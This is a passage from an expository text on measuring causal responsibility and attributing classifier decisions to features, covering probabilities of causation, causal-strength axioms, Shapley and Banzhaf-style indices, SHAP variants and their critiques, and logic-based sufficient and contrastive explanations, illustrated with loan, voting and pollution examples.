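| Man | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 |

Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and the bank refuses both again. We score each trait while holding the other fixed. Bob would get the loan with good credit but not with bad credit whenever the bank checks him and makes no exception. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.95, so his credit has a PNS of about 0.86. His gender has a PN of 0 because no woman with bad credit gets a loan. These scores match the intuitive account of Bob's refusal.

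Alice's scores do not. Her gender has a PNS of 0.045 and her credit has a PNS of 0.18, four times as high. Since the bank always refuses women with bad credit, each PNS is the chance that she would have got the loan if only that trait had changed. As in the original example, becoming a man would mostly have led to a failed check, whereas better credit now gives a woman some chance of a loan. Credit has the higher PNS because improving it would have helped her more, but the bank probably never looked at her credit.

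The bank checks the credit of one woman in five, so the refusal alone does not prove that it skipped Alice's check. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore want a score that gives her credit some responsibility, but less than her gender. If we learn that the bank did skip the check, the PN of her credit drops to 0, because better credit could not have helped her, and her gender ranks first. Part of the wrong ranking therefore comes from leaving out evidence about what happened. But the PN of her gender stays below 0.05, which is very low for a near-ban on women, because changing her gender also triggers the credit check.

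The remedy is the same as in the yes-or-no version of the case. If we hold "check failed" at "no" and make Alice a man, the chance of a loan rises to about 0.9. PN, PS and PNS have no witnesses, so a change has all its consequences, including those along routes that were inactive in the actual case. Urbaniak and colleagues add witnesses in their own score, Probabilistic Causal Impact, which averages tests of necessity and sufficiency over many sets of changed inputs and witnesses.

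Treatment effects have the same weakness when people use them to explain single cases. The average treatment effect of an input is the average outcome if everyone had the input minus the average outcome if nobody had it. At the bank, good credit raises the chance of a loan by 0.518 on average, and being a man raises it by 0.383. A conditional treatment effect is the same difference within a subgroup. Good credit adds 0.18 among women, and being a man adds 0.045 among people with bad credit. These are the same scores as before for Alice, and they give the same mistaken ranking.

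The conditional effect of gender is also the same for Alice and Bob, because it compares men who have bad credit with women who have bad credit, whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Yet gender kept Alice from a check and only exposed Bob to one. Missing this difference is not a defect when forecasting what would happen if the bank changed its policy, which is what treatment effects are usually used for.

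### The case for the difference

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, also defends the average treatment effect on philosophical grounds, arguing that the default measure of how strongly a cause C promotes an effect E should be the difference P(E | C) − P(E | not C). The probabilities are those that hold after an intervention on C. Ice cream sales and swimming pool visits, for example, rise together in hot weather, but neither causes the other, and closing the pools would not affect ice cream sales.

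Sprenger begins with a condition called Generalized Difference-Making. The strength of C as a cause of E must depend only on the probability of E given C and the probability of E given some alternative to C. It must never fall as the first probability rises, or rise as the second does. Many measures meet this condition, and Tian and Pearl's results link three of the main ones to the probabilities of causation, provided that exogeneity and monotonicity hold.

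| Measure | Formula | Link to PN, PS or PNS | Separability | Multiplicativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p − q | equals PNS | yes | yes |
| Ratio | p/q | same ranking as PN | no | no |
| Causal power | (p − q)/(1 − q) | equals PS | no | no |
| Rise above the base rate | p − P(E) | none | yes | no |
| Probability given the cause | p | none | no | no |

The last two columns refer to the axioms that select the difference. *Separability of Effects* applies when we broaden an effect by adding another possible result that excludes the original one. The cause's strength should rise if the cause makes the added result more likely, fall if the cause makes it less likely, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose extra assignments raise the share of students who pass with honours from 10% to 20%, and the share who get an ordinary pass from 50% to 60%. Because the assignments make an ordinary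 pass more likely, their strength should rise when we broaden the effect from honours to any pass. The difference rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.33.

*Multiplicativity* says that when C affects E only through an intermediate X, the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its links. If C raises the chance of X from 0.1 to 0.6, and X raises the chance of E from 0.3 to 0.7, then C raises the chance of E from 0.34 to 0.54. The differences in probability meet this condition, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The ratios do not, since the links have ratios of 6 and about 2.3, which multiply to about 14, while the whole chain has a ratio of about 1.6.

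With "not C" as the alternative, either axiom alone singles out the difference, apart from rescalings that don't change any ranking. Separability would also permit the rise above the base rate, which Sprenger rejects for a separate reason. In a trial with 100 treated and 50 untreated patients, that measure can never exceed 1/3. If the group sizes are swapped, its maximum is 2/3. The strength of a drug should not depend on how many people the experimenters chose to treat.

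The axioms are plausible but not the only options. Sprenger defends multiplying strengths along a causal chain partly because it is the simplest rule under which a chain is never stronger than its weakest link, and concedes that other rules may also work. Different axioms can also lead to a different measure. If a drug causes two independent side effects equally strongly, one might want its strength for both together to equal its strength for each, and this requirement leads to a ratio of logarithms.

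Sprenger objects to the ratio because adding an irrelevant effect doesn't change it. Suppose a painkiller raises the chance of headache relief from 20% to 60% and has no influence on cholesterol, which falls in 10% of patients anyway. The chance of both relief and lower cholesterol then rises from 2% to 6%. The ratio is 3 in either case, so a doctor might conclude that the drug is just as good at producing both benefits together as at relieving headaches. The difference is 0.4 for relief alone but only 0.04 for both benefits.

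This objection is convincing for someone choosing a treatment, but much less so for someone explaining a result. Suppose a patient took the painkiller and got both benefits. The cholesterol would have fallen anyway, so the drug was exactly as necessary for the two benefits together as for the headache relief alone, and PN is rightly 2/3 in each case. The property that makes the ratio unsuitable as a guide to action is therefore one we want in a measure of necessity after the fact.

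Medical researchers have another reason to resist using the difference, because it can vary between groups even when a drug works the same way in each. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, consider penicillin, which can cause a dangerous allergic reaction. To use exaggerated numbers, suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have a trait that makes a drug trigger a reaction. Without the drug, nobody in the first group would have a reaction, but half of the second group would. The drug raises the risk from 0 to 10% in the first group and from 50% to 55% in the second, because half of the susceptible people there would have reacted anyway. The difference is therefore 0.1 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, while causal power is 0.1 in both.

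Huitfeldt and colleagues therefore recommend causal power for treatments that increase a risk and a version of the ratio for treatments that reduce one. Sprenger considers this combination and rejects it, again because irrelevant effects do not dilute it in cases of prevention. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that the stability they want depends on strong assumptions: the trait must be equally common in both groups and unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and the drug must never prevent a reaction. Where these hold, causal power is better for applying a trial's result to a new patient, and the difference better describes what the drug did in the group that took it.

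The difference also fails in cases of preemption. In an example Sprenger discusses, an assassin poisons the king's wine, and a reliable second assassin will shoot the king if he does not drink it. The king drinks it and dies. The difference is close to 0, because he would almost certainly have died without the poison. The probability of death given the poison, taken by itself, is close to 1, which seems nearer the truth. But that measure would also make an umbrella a strong cause of staying dry in a desert, where people would stay dry without one. Sprenger replies that the difference measures how much an intervention would change the outcome in a given context, and the poison changed very little. Sprenger expressly sets aside whether the difference can also measure how far the poison was responsible for this particular death.

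## Dividing one outcome among several inputs

Someone splitting a bill, or explaining how a program arrived at a credit rating, may want parts that add up to the whole, which degrees of responsibility and probabilities of causation don't have to do. The best-known way to calculate such parts is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the proceeds of cooperation.

### Averaging over orders

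The calculation needs a set of players and a function v that gives the value each group of players would achieve without the others. Imagine that the players join one at a time and that each gets credit for the change in value when they join. This credit may depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For player i among n players,

φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

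It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to the value of the whole group minus the value of the empty group.
- *Symmetry.* Two players get the same score if adding either one to any group of the others has the same effect.
- *Null player.* A player who never changes the value of any group gets 0.
- *Additivity.* If v is the sum of two other value functions, each player's score is the sum of their scores under those two.

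In *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024) call this approach principled because it starts from the desired properties and derives the formula from them.

In the elections among eleven voters, the players are the people who voted for the winner, and a group has value 1 if it contains at least six of them and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the voters join in, the sixth gets all the credit. Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 race is equally likely to be sixth, so each scores 1/6. In the 11–0 landslide, each voter scores 1/11.

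The scores differ only because the outcome is divided among more people in the landslide than in the close race, so they don't show that only the votes in the close race were decisive. The forest fires are a clearer example, because the lightning and the match score 1/2 each whether the fire needed both or either was enough. Efficiency and symmetry alone require this, since together they give interchangeable inputs equal shares of the whole, however redundant each input was.

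Additivity is natural for money. If pollution costs a fishery $10,000 and a hotel $5,000, a polluter's share of the total loss should be the sum of its shares of the two losses. Additivity is harder to defend for an indivisible event. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, object that combining two games produces a new structure of causal relations, and that there is no reason for its scores to be sums of the scores in the original games.

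### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees start instead from the NESS test, a legal test that counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held. Suppose three people lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger when two could have done it. None of the three was needed, so none passes the but-for test. But any two were enough, and within each pair both were needed, so the NESS test counts all three as causes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s.

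Whether an action was necessary to one particular sufficient set is a yes-or-no matter. Braham and van Hees get a degree by counting the sets:

degree of causation = (number of sufficient sets in which the action is necessary) / (total of these numbers for all the actions)

For votes, this is the Banzhaf power index applied to the people who voted for the result and normalised so that the scores sum to 1. Identical voters get equal shares, so it gives the same scores as the Shapley value in both elections. The two measures can differ when the players have different roles.

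In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee of five adopts a proposal if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five support it. Voter 1 is necessary to every sufficient set that includes voter 1 and at most two of the others, and there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 such sets. Each of the others is necessary only to sets of exactly three voters that exclude voter 1, and belongs to three of those. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so voter 1 scores 11/23. Voter 1's Shapley value is 3/5, because voter 1 gets the credit when joining first, second or third out of five.

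| Score | Voter 1 | Each other voter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Shapley value | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | 11/23, about 0.48 | 3/23, about 0.13 | 1 |
| The same, counting only minimal sets | 1/13, about 0.08 | 3/13, about 0.23 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, whereas the Banzhaf count gives each group the same weight, so medium-sized groups get the most total weight because there are more of them. The last row of the table shows why Braham and van Hees reject the usual, stricter version of the NESS test, which allows only sets with no unnecessary members. Voter 1 can pass the proposal alone and so belongs to only one minimal set, which gives the most powerful voter the lowest score. Chockler and Halpern's count, in the top row, does no better, because every voter is two changes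 away from being decisive and so gets the same score.

The choice of players can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would kill all the fish. Each firm scores 1/3. If one firm then buys another and dumps both toxins, scoring by firm gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the river contains the same toxins as before. Braham and van Hees therefore treat every separate action as a player and add up the scores of each firm's actions, so the merged firm scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. They handle quantities of one toxin in the same way, by dividing them into equal portions.

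Oddly, this means that the lethal amount doesn't affect the scores for the river that receives 100 kilograms of pollutant from company A and 60 from company B. The portions are interchangeable, so each company's score is its share of the pollutant, 5/8 for A and 3/8 for B, whether the lethal amount is 120 kilograms, 80 or 50. With companies as players, the Shapley value gives each company 1/2 when the lethal amount is 120 or 50 kilograms, and gives A all of the credit when it is 80. With portions as players, it also gives 5/8 and 3/8 in all three cases.

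### Shares and absolute amounts

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, accept the NESS test but reject dividing responsibility into shares. Suppose three people all vote for a bill. Each could have blocked it alone if the rule requires unanimity, but not if two votes are enough. Any method of equal shares gives each person 1/3 under both rules, but Felsenthal and Machover think each is clearly more responsible under the unanimity rule.

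They also show that the normalised count can move in the wrong direction. Seven shareholders hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 shares, a bill needs 11, and everyone votes for it. The largest shareholder scores 11/23, or about 0.478. If that shareholder buys one of the single shares before the vote, their score falls to 17/36, or about 0.472, although they cast more votes for the bill. No bill can pass without their support, before or after the purchase. Their score falls only because the denominator grows relative to their own count.

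This second argument counts against the Banzhaf index in particular, since the largest shareholder's Shapley value rises in the same example, from 11/21 to 8/15. The comparison of voting rules counts against both indices, because any method that gives identical players equal parts of a fixed total produces the same scores under the two rules.

Felsenthal and Machover propose dividing instead by the number of winning groups, which are the groups of actual supporters that would have been large enough to win on their own. A voter's score is the fraction of these groups in which that voter is necessary. In the 6–5 race, only the full group of six supporters is large enough, so each of them scores 1. In the landslide, there are 1,024 winning groups and each voter is necessary to 252 of them, so each scores about 0.25.

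| Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value and Braham–van Hees | Felsenthal and Machover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 3/4 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0.43 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 0.25 |

The scores in the last column again distinguish decisive votes from redundant ones, but they no longer add up to one victory. That is acceptable when the aim is to explain how much depended on a particular vote. Braham and van Hees apply the fixed total only to causal contribution, and allow that moral responsibility need not have one.

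### Features as players

In explanation, the Shapley value is now used mainly in machine learning. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the input features of a predictive model as players. The value of a set of features is the model's average prediction when those features are fixed as in the case being explained and the rest are "absent". With no features present, this is the average prediction over all cases, so by efficiency the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and that average.

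A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so absence has to mean drawing the feature's value from some distribution. There are three common choices:

- *Observational.* Draw the absent features from cases that share the values of the present ones.
- *Interventional.* Draw the absent features from the whole population, whatever the present ones are. This corresponds to changing some of the program's inputs and leaving the others alone.
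- *Causal.* Draw the absent features from the distribution that would result if someone intervened in the world to give the present ones their values.

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with a high salary and ignores everything else, though applicants also report whether they own a car. Half of the applicants have a high salary, half own a car, and 90% of car owners have a high salary. An applicant with both is approved, which counts as an outcome of 1. The average outcome is 0.5, so the scores of the two features have to add up to the difference of 0.5.

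Under the observational choice, knowing only that the applicant owns a car raises the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9. Car ownership therefore gets a credit of 0.4 if it comes first in the order and 0 if it comes second. Its score is the average, 0.2, although the model never uses it.

| Meaning of "absent" | Salary | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
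| Causal, if high salaries lead people to buy cars | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if owning a car leads to better-paid work | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The car's credit in the last row is justified because the car helped the applicant get the salary that the bank rewards. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which introduced the causal version, therefore interprets the null-player axiom to mean that a feature gets 0 only if it has no direct or indirect effect on the prediction.

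*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the observational choice confuses association with causation and that the interventional one is correct. It adds that parts of the SHAP software already approximated the interventional quantity, although the accompanying theory described the observational one, so some later attempts to improve the software made it worse. There is also a case for the observational version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer it for managing risk, because the interventional version tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A model's output for such a person is close to arbitrary and can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features.

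The versions give the same scores only when features are independent, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley scores name the version used. The interventional version is the natural one for finding out which inputs a program uses. It can't show how an applicant came to have those inputs, because that requires a causal model of the world outside the program.

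### Alice and Bob again

At the original Old Boys' Club Bank, being a woman and having bad credit are each enough for a refusal. The Shapley value and the Braham–van Hees index therefore both assign half of Alice's refusal to her credit, even though the bank never checked it.

Urbaniak and colleagues calculate SHAP scores for the version of the bank with exceptions. The average applicant has a 0.281 chance of a loan, and Alice's chance is 0, so SHAP divides 0.281 between her two traits. The chance is 0.09 among women and about 0.023 among people with bad credit.

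| Order | Credit to gender | Credit to credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 0.281 − 0.09 = 0.191 | 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 |
| Credit history first | 0.023 − 0 = 0.023 | 0.281 − 0.023 = 0.259 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.107 | 0.174 |

Alice's credit history again outranks her gender because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and half of the applicants are men, for whom credit history matters a great deal. The scores include this effect even though it played no part in her outcome. Correlation does not explain this mistake, although Urbaniak and colleagues attribute such mistakes to SHAP's reliance on it. Gender and credit history are independent at this bank, so all three meanings of "absent" give the same scores.

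Urbaniak and colleagues also object that gender's score is the same size, 0.107, for Alice and for Bob, whose credit has a score of 0.343. This objection is less convincing because the two gender scores have opposite signs, which correctly reflect that being a woman raised Alice's chance of refusal and being a man lowered Bob's.

They call the method in *Causal Shapley Values* "Causal SHAP", and it gives identical results because neither trait affects the other. They then add "check failed" as a third feature, so the method can use the fact that serves as a witness in the actual-cause analysis. Alice's scores become 0.097 for gender, 0.176 for credit and 0.007 for the failed check, so the ranking is still wrong. A variable treated as a player is absent in some orders, whereas a witness keeps its actual value throughout the comparison.

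Causal SHAP has no defined value for Bob. He failed the check, so the calculation has to set "check failed" to "yes" and then draw his credit at random. Half the time this produces someone with good credit who failed a credit check, and the bank's rules give no prediction for such a person. The interventional version of SHAP is undefined for both applicants for the same reason. A trained classifier would return some number for such a person, but no data would support it.

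### Effects, suppressors and changed mechanisms

Correlation does cause trouble in another example from Urbaniak and colleagues. A signal X passes to M with some noise, and M passes it to Y with more noise. All three variables average 0.5, and in the case at hand each equals 1. Urbaniak and colleagues train an ideal model to predict each variable from the other two.

| Predicted variable | SHAP scores | Causal SHAP scores |
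|---|---|---|
| Y | X 0.25, M 0.25 | X 0.25, M 0.25 |
| M | X 0.31, Y 0.19 | X 0.375, Y 0.125 |
| X | M 0.22, Y 0.14 | M 0.36, Y 0 |

Y comes last in the chain and causes neither X nor M, yet SHAP gives it credit for both. Causal SHAP removes the credit for X because the model predicting X does not use Y once it has M. The credit for M remains because the model predicting M does use Y as evidence. These scores are accurate for what produced a prediction, but it is a mistake to read them as scores for what produced the thing predicted. If all three variables had been at their average of 0.5, every score would have been 0, because the prediction would have equaled the average, leaving nothing to divide.

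A variant called do-Shapley addresses the mismatch by replacing the model's prediction with the outcome itself. The value of a set of features is then the expected outcome after an intervention fixes them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats do-Shapley as another name for causal Shapley values, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that the two can differ greatly when the features are effects of the outcome.

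Suppose that a blood marker equals the severity of a disease plus the amount of recent exercise, and that severity and exercise both average 0. A good model predicts severity by subtracting exercise from the marker. Exercise is a "suppressor", an input that has no association with the disease but helps the model by removing noise from the marker. For a patient with a marker of 3 and exercise of 2, the prediction is 1. Causal Shapley values give the marker 2 and exercise −1, as though exercise protected against the disease. Do-Shapley gives both of them 0, which is right about the disease, because neither causes it, but explains none of the prediction.

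The confusingly titled *Causal SHAP* (2025) presents a different method. It learns a causal graph from the data, estimates each feature's total effect on the target, multiplies the feature's Shapley score by a weight based on that effect, and rescales the results. Any mistakes in the learned graph therefore carry over into the scores.

The division has a firmer meaning when there are two real states to compare. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, explain why an industrial system's alarm score rises between normal operation and an incident. Their players are the changes in the system's mechanisms. When a change is left out, its mechanism works as it did in normal operation, and the effects of the remaining changes spread through the causal model. The players' scores add up to the whole rise in the average alarm score.

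Takada and Shingaki separate changes in how a component responds to others from changes in the random disturbances that reach it directly. Suppose one component's changed response lowers the alarm score by 4 while its stronger disturbances raise it by 5, and a second component raises the score by 2. If each component is treated as one player, the first component's two effects combine to a score of only 1. It then looks less important than the second, although removing its disturbances would do the most to clear the alarm. Reading the scores as causal assumes that the disturbances are independent, so a hidden common cause can make that reading wrong.

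Calculating Shapley scores exactly generally takes exponential time, because n players form 2ⁿ groups to evaluate. For linear systems and common kinds of alarm score, though, Takada and Shingaki's method calculates all the scores exactly in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of variables.

### Limits on what the scores can reveal

People often use SHAP scores to predict what a model would do if an input changed. For example, a rejected applicant who sees a large score for income might infer that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that such inferences can be no better than random guessing. This problem is more general than the logic-based counterexamples in which SHAP ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones.

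The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

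The problem can arise with a single feature. Two models rate applicants by income alone. Both give someone who earns $50,000 a rating of 0.6, and both have an average rating of 0.4, so any complete method must give income a score of 0.2 in each. But just above $50,000, the rating rises with income in one model and falls in the other. The applicant can't tell from the score which model the bank is using. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models that add up many such curves.

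The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include pairs like this one, which is true of neural networks. It also assumes that the comparison population extends beyond the range of changes being considered, so that differences near the applicant can be offset elsewhere without altering the average. Under these conditions, any rule for inferring a model's behaviour from the scores will, for some models, raise false alarms at least as often as it detects the behaviour. This limit also applies to using the scores to advise applicants or to check whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

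The result concerns the worst case, so a feature's score can still predict the effect of a change in some models. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so one can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change. For very small changes, the model's gradient gives the effect directly. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The score of 0.2 still correctly measures how far income put the applicant above the average, and the theorem doesn't show that SHAP divides the prediction wrongly.

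Correlated features also limit what a ranking can do, even without exact scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. If salary and tax paid carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on tax. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so the order of the two features is effectively random. Caraker and colleagues checked the argument with 305 theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker. Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over many trained models. The resulting ranking is stable, but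 it leaves salary and tax roughly tied and no longer describes the particular model that made the decision.

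## Yes-or-no explanations of classifiers and the scores built from them

One can also explain a classifier's decision without scores, by finding a set of feature values that guarantees it. The guarantee holds for every possible input with those values, so it doesn't depend on a comparison population or on how "absent" is defined. Computer scientists call this formal or logic-based explanation. Some of them regard it as a replacement for SHAP, which they consider misleading.

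### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A set of features is sufficient for a decision if holding those features at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *minimal sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any member. A *minimal contrastive reason* is a set of features such that changing only those features could reverse the decision, and changing any smaller part of the set could not. "Minimal" only means that the set has no unnecessary members, so one decision can have minimal reasons of different sizes.

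Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, illustrate these ideas with a function of three yes-or-no features. We can read it as the policy of a bank that judges existing customers by their repayment record and newcomers by their salary:

approve = (existing customer and good record) or (newcomer and high salary)

Carla and Dan are both existing customers with high salaries. Carla has a good record with her lenders and gets a loan. Dan has a bad record and the bank refuses him.

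| | Carla (approved) | Dan (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reasons | {customer, record}, {record, salary} | {customer, record} |
| Minimal contrastive reasons | {record}, {customer, salary} | {customer}, {record} |
| Relevant features | all three | customer, record |

Carla's good record and high salary guarantee approval because she would pass whichever test the bank applied. Dan would have got the loan with a better record. He would also have got it if he had applied as a newcomer, because the bank would then have looked at his salary. A contrastive reason with one member is a feature that passes the but-for test.

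Every minimal sufficient reason shares a feature with every minimal contrastive reason. Otherwise one could reverse the decision without changing the features that guarantee it. The reasons of each kind are exactly the minimal sets of features that share a feature with every reason of the other kind, so either list determines the other.

A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, or equivalently to at least one minimal contrastive reason. Dan's salary is irrelevant because any set of features that guarantees his refusal still does so without his salary, and any change that reverses the refusal still does so if his salary stays the same.

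Contrastive reasons also show which features could reverse the decision if changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an applicant can't reliably infer this from SHAP scores. However, contrastive reasons don't specify the new values, and an applicant may be unable to change the features they contain.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva calculate exact Shapley values for the same function. They use SHAP's game, in which the value of a set of features is the function's average output when those features are held fixed, and they treat all combinations of the other features as equally likely. The bank approves half of the eight possible applicants, so Carla's scores must add up to 1/2 and Dan's to −1/2.

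| Feature | Carla's score | Dan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 0 | −1/4 |
| Record | 3/8 | −3/8 |
| Salary | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Dan's salary scores 1/8 although it is irrelevant. In the two orders where salary comes first, it raises the average approval rate from 1/2 to 3/4. In the one order where it comes second, after his record, it raises the rate from 1/4 to 1/2. It changes nothing in the other three of the six orders, so its average credit is (3 × 1/4)/6 = 1/8.

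Carla's customer status has the opposite problem. It is relevant but scores 0, because it adds 1/4 when it comes after her record alone and subtracts 1/4 when it comes after her salary alone, and these effects cancel.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four features that we can read as an alarm. The alarm sounds if it is armed and exactly one of three doors is open. Suppose that it is armed, all three doors are shut, and it is silent. The three shut doors are the only minimal set of features that guarantees the silence. Whether the alarm is armed is not in that set, so it is irrelevant. But each door scores about −0.12 and the arming scores about 0.17, because an armed alarm is more likely to sound than the average one.

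Huang and Marques-Silva checked how common such cases are by examining all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features on each of their sixteen inputs.

| Problem | Functions where it occurs for at least one input | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
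| The first and third problems occur together | 3.96% | 5,728 |

Rankings here ignore the sign of a score. The percentages make the problems look more common than they are, because a function counts if the problem occurs for any of its sixteen inputs. Among the 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most a tenth, and a relevant feature scores 0 in at most 4.1%. In the alarm example, an irrelevant feature has the largest score, which is rarer still. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports this result for some input in only 1.9% of the functions.

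Most functions of four features don't resemble the classifiers a bank would use, so results from trained classifiers matter more. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with between six and ten features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% of the predictions for one dataset and in 25% to 59% for the others. The SHAP software, which approximates Shapley values, reproduced the exact ranking of the features in only 3.5% of cases, so its users also face approximation errors.

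*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. The proof doesn't show that they are common. For five features, for example, it guarantees that a relevant feature scores 0 in at least 14 of the more than four billion possible functions, although the real number may be far higher.

### Two meanings of influence

The critics cite a claim in the early literature on Shapley explanations that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of 0. The claim is true if "influence" means changing an average prediction. High salaries raise the average approval rate at Dan's bank, so the null-player axiom doesn't require his salary to score 0. The converse of the axiom is false, because a feature can also score 0 when its effects cancel, as Carla's customer status does.

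Dividing the features into just two players makes the difference easier to see. If one player is a set S and the other is the rest of the features, the Shapley value of S is

½ × [v(S) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(everything) − v(the rest)]

The first bracket measures how far S moves the prediction by itself, and the second measures how far the prediction would move back without S. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses this connection to show that searching for sets that are both sufficient and necessary also means searching for sets with high Shapley values. For Dan's salary, the first bracket is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 and the second is 0. His salary therefore gets credit only for changing the prediction when nothing else about him is known, since adding it to the rest of his application doesn't change the prediction.

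Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in criticizing SHAP in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*. SHAP measures changes in an expected output, whereas the voting indices that inspired it measure how often a voter is critical to a winning group. They conclude that SHAP's formula is right but should be applied to a different game.

SHAP's scores correctly divide the difference between Dan's prediction and the average, so a defender of SHAP can accept the distinction and keep the scores. But they don't explain why the bank refused Dan, because they count the effect of salary on newcomers, and he isn't one. The same mistake affected Alice's score at the Old Boys' Club Bank, which included the effect of credit on men.

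Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show how large such effects can be. Suppose a model rates applicants by two yes-or-no features. Everyone with the first feature gets a rating of 1. Those without it get 3 if they have the second feature and −5 if they don't. For an applicant with both, the first feature guarantees the rating of 1, yet its score is 0 and the second feature's score is 1. Changing only the ratings of applicants who lack the first feature can make the second feature's score as large as one likes while the first feature's score stays at 0.

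*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two objections to the critics' case: that Shapley values for a model can be defined in other ways, and that the examples are small. The decision trees partly address the second objection, but exact Shapley values are impractical to calculate for most complex classifiers, so it is hard to check how often their rankings are wrong.

Relevance is an imperfect standard for judging scores, however. Alice's gender and her bad credit are each a minimal sufficient reason for her refusal by the original Old Boys' Club Bank, so her credit counts as relevant even though the bank never checked it. The definitions use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish the rule that refused Alice from one that would have refused her anyway. They work better for Bob, whose credit is the only minimal sufficient reason for the bank's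 decision.

### Scores built from minimal reasons

Minimal sufficient reasons don't rank features by importance. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three minimal sufficient reasons: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender reports only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part or whether it mattered more than age.

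Several scores summarise the whole list of reasons instead. Létoffé et al. and Marques-Silva et al. keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. If features are added one at a time, a feature's score is the fraction of orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient. For Carla, the record scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. For Dan, customer status and the record score 1/2 each and salary scores 0. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The Banzhaf index also has this property when computed from the same set values.

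Biradar and colleagues work directly from the list:

- The *Holler–Packel index* counts the minimal sufficient reasons that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan–Packel index* adds up 1/size for each of those reasons, so small reasons count for more.
- The *Responsibility index* is 1/size for the smallest of them.

In the lender example, the Holler–Packel index gives every feature 1. The other two give the credit score and the bank balance 1 each, and age and purpose 1/2 each. This seems right, since either of the first two is enough for approval by itself. Shapley scores on the sufficiency game give the same order, with 5/12 for each of the first two and 1/12 for each of the others.

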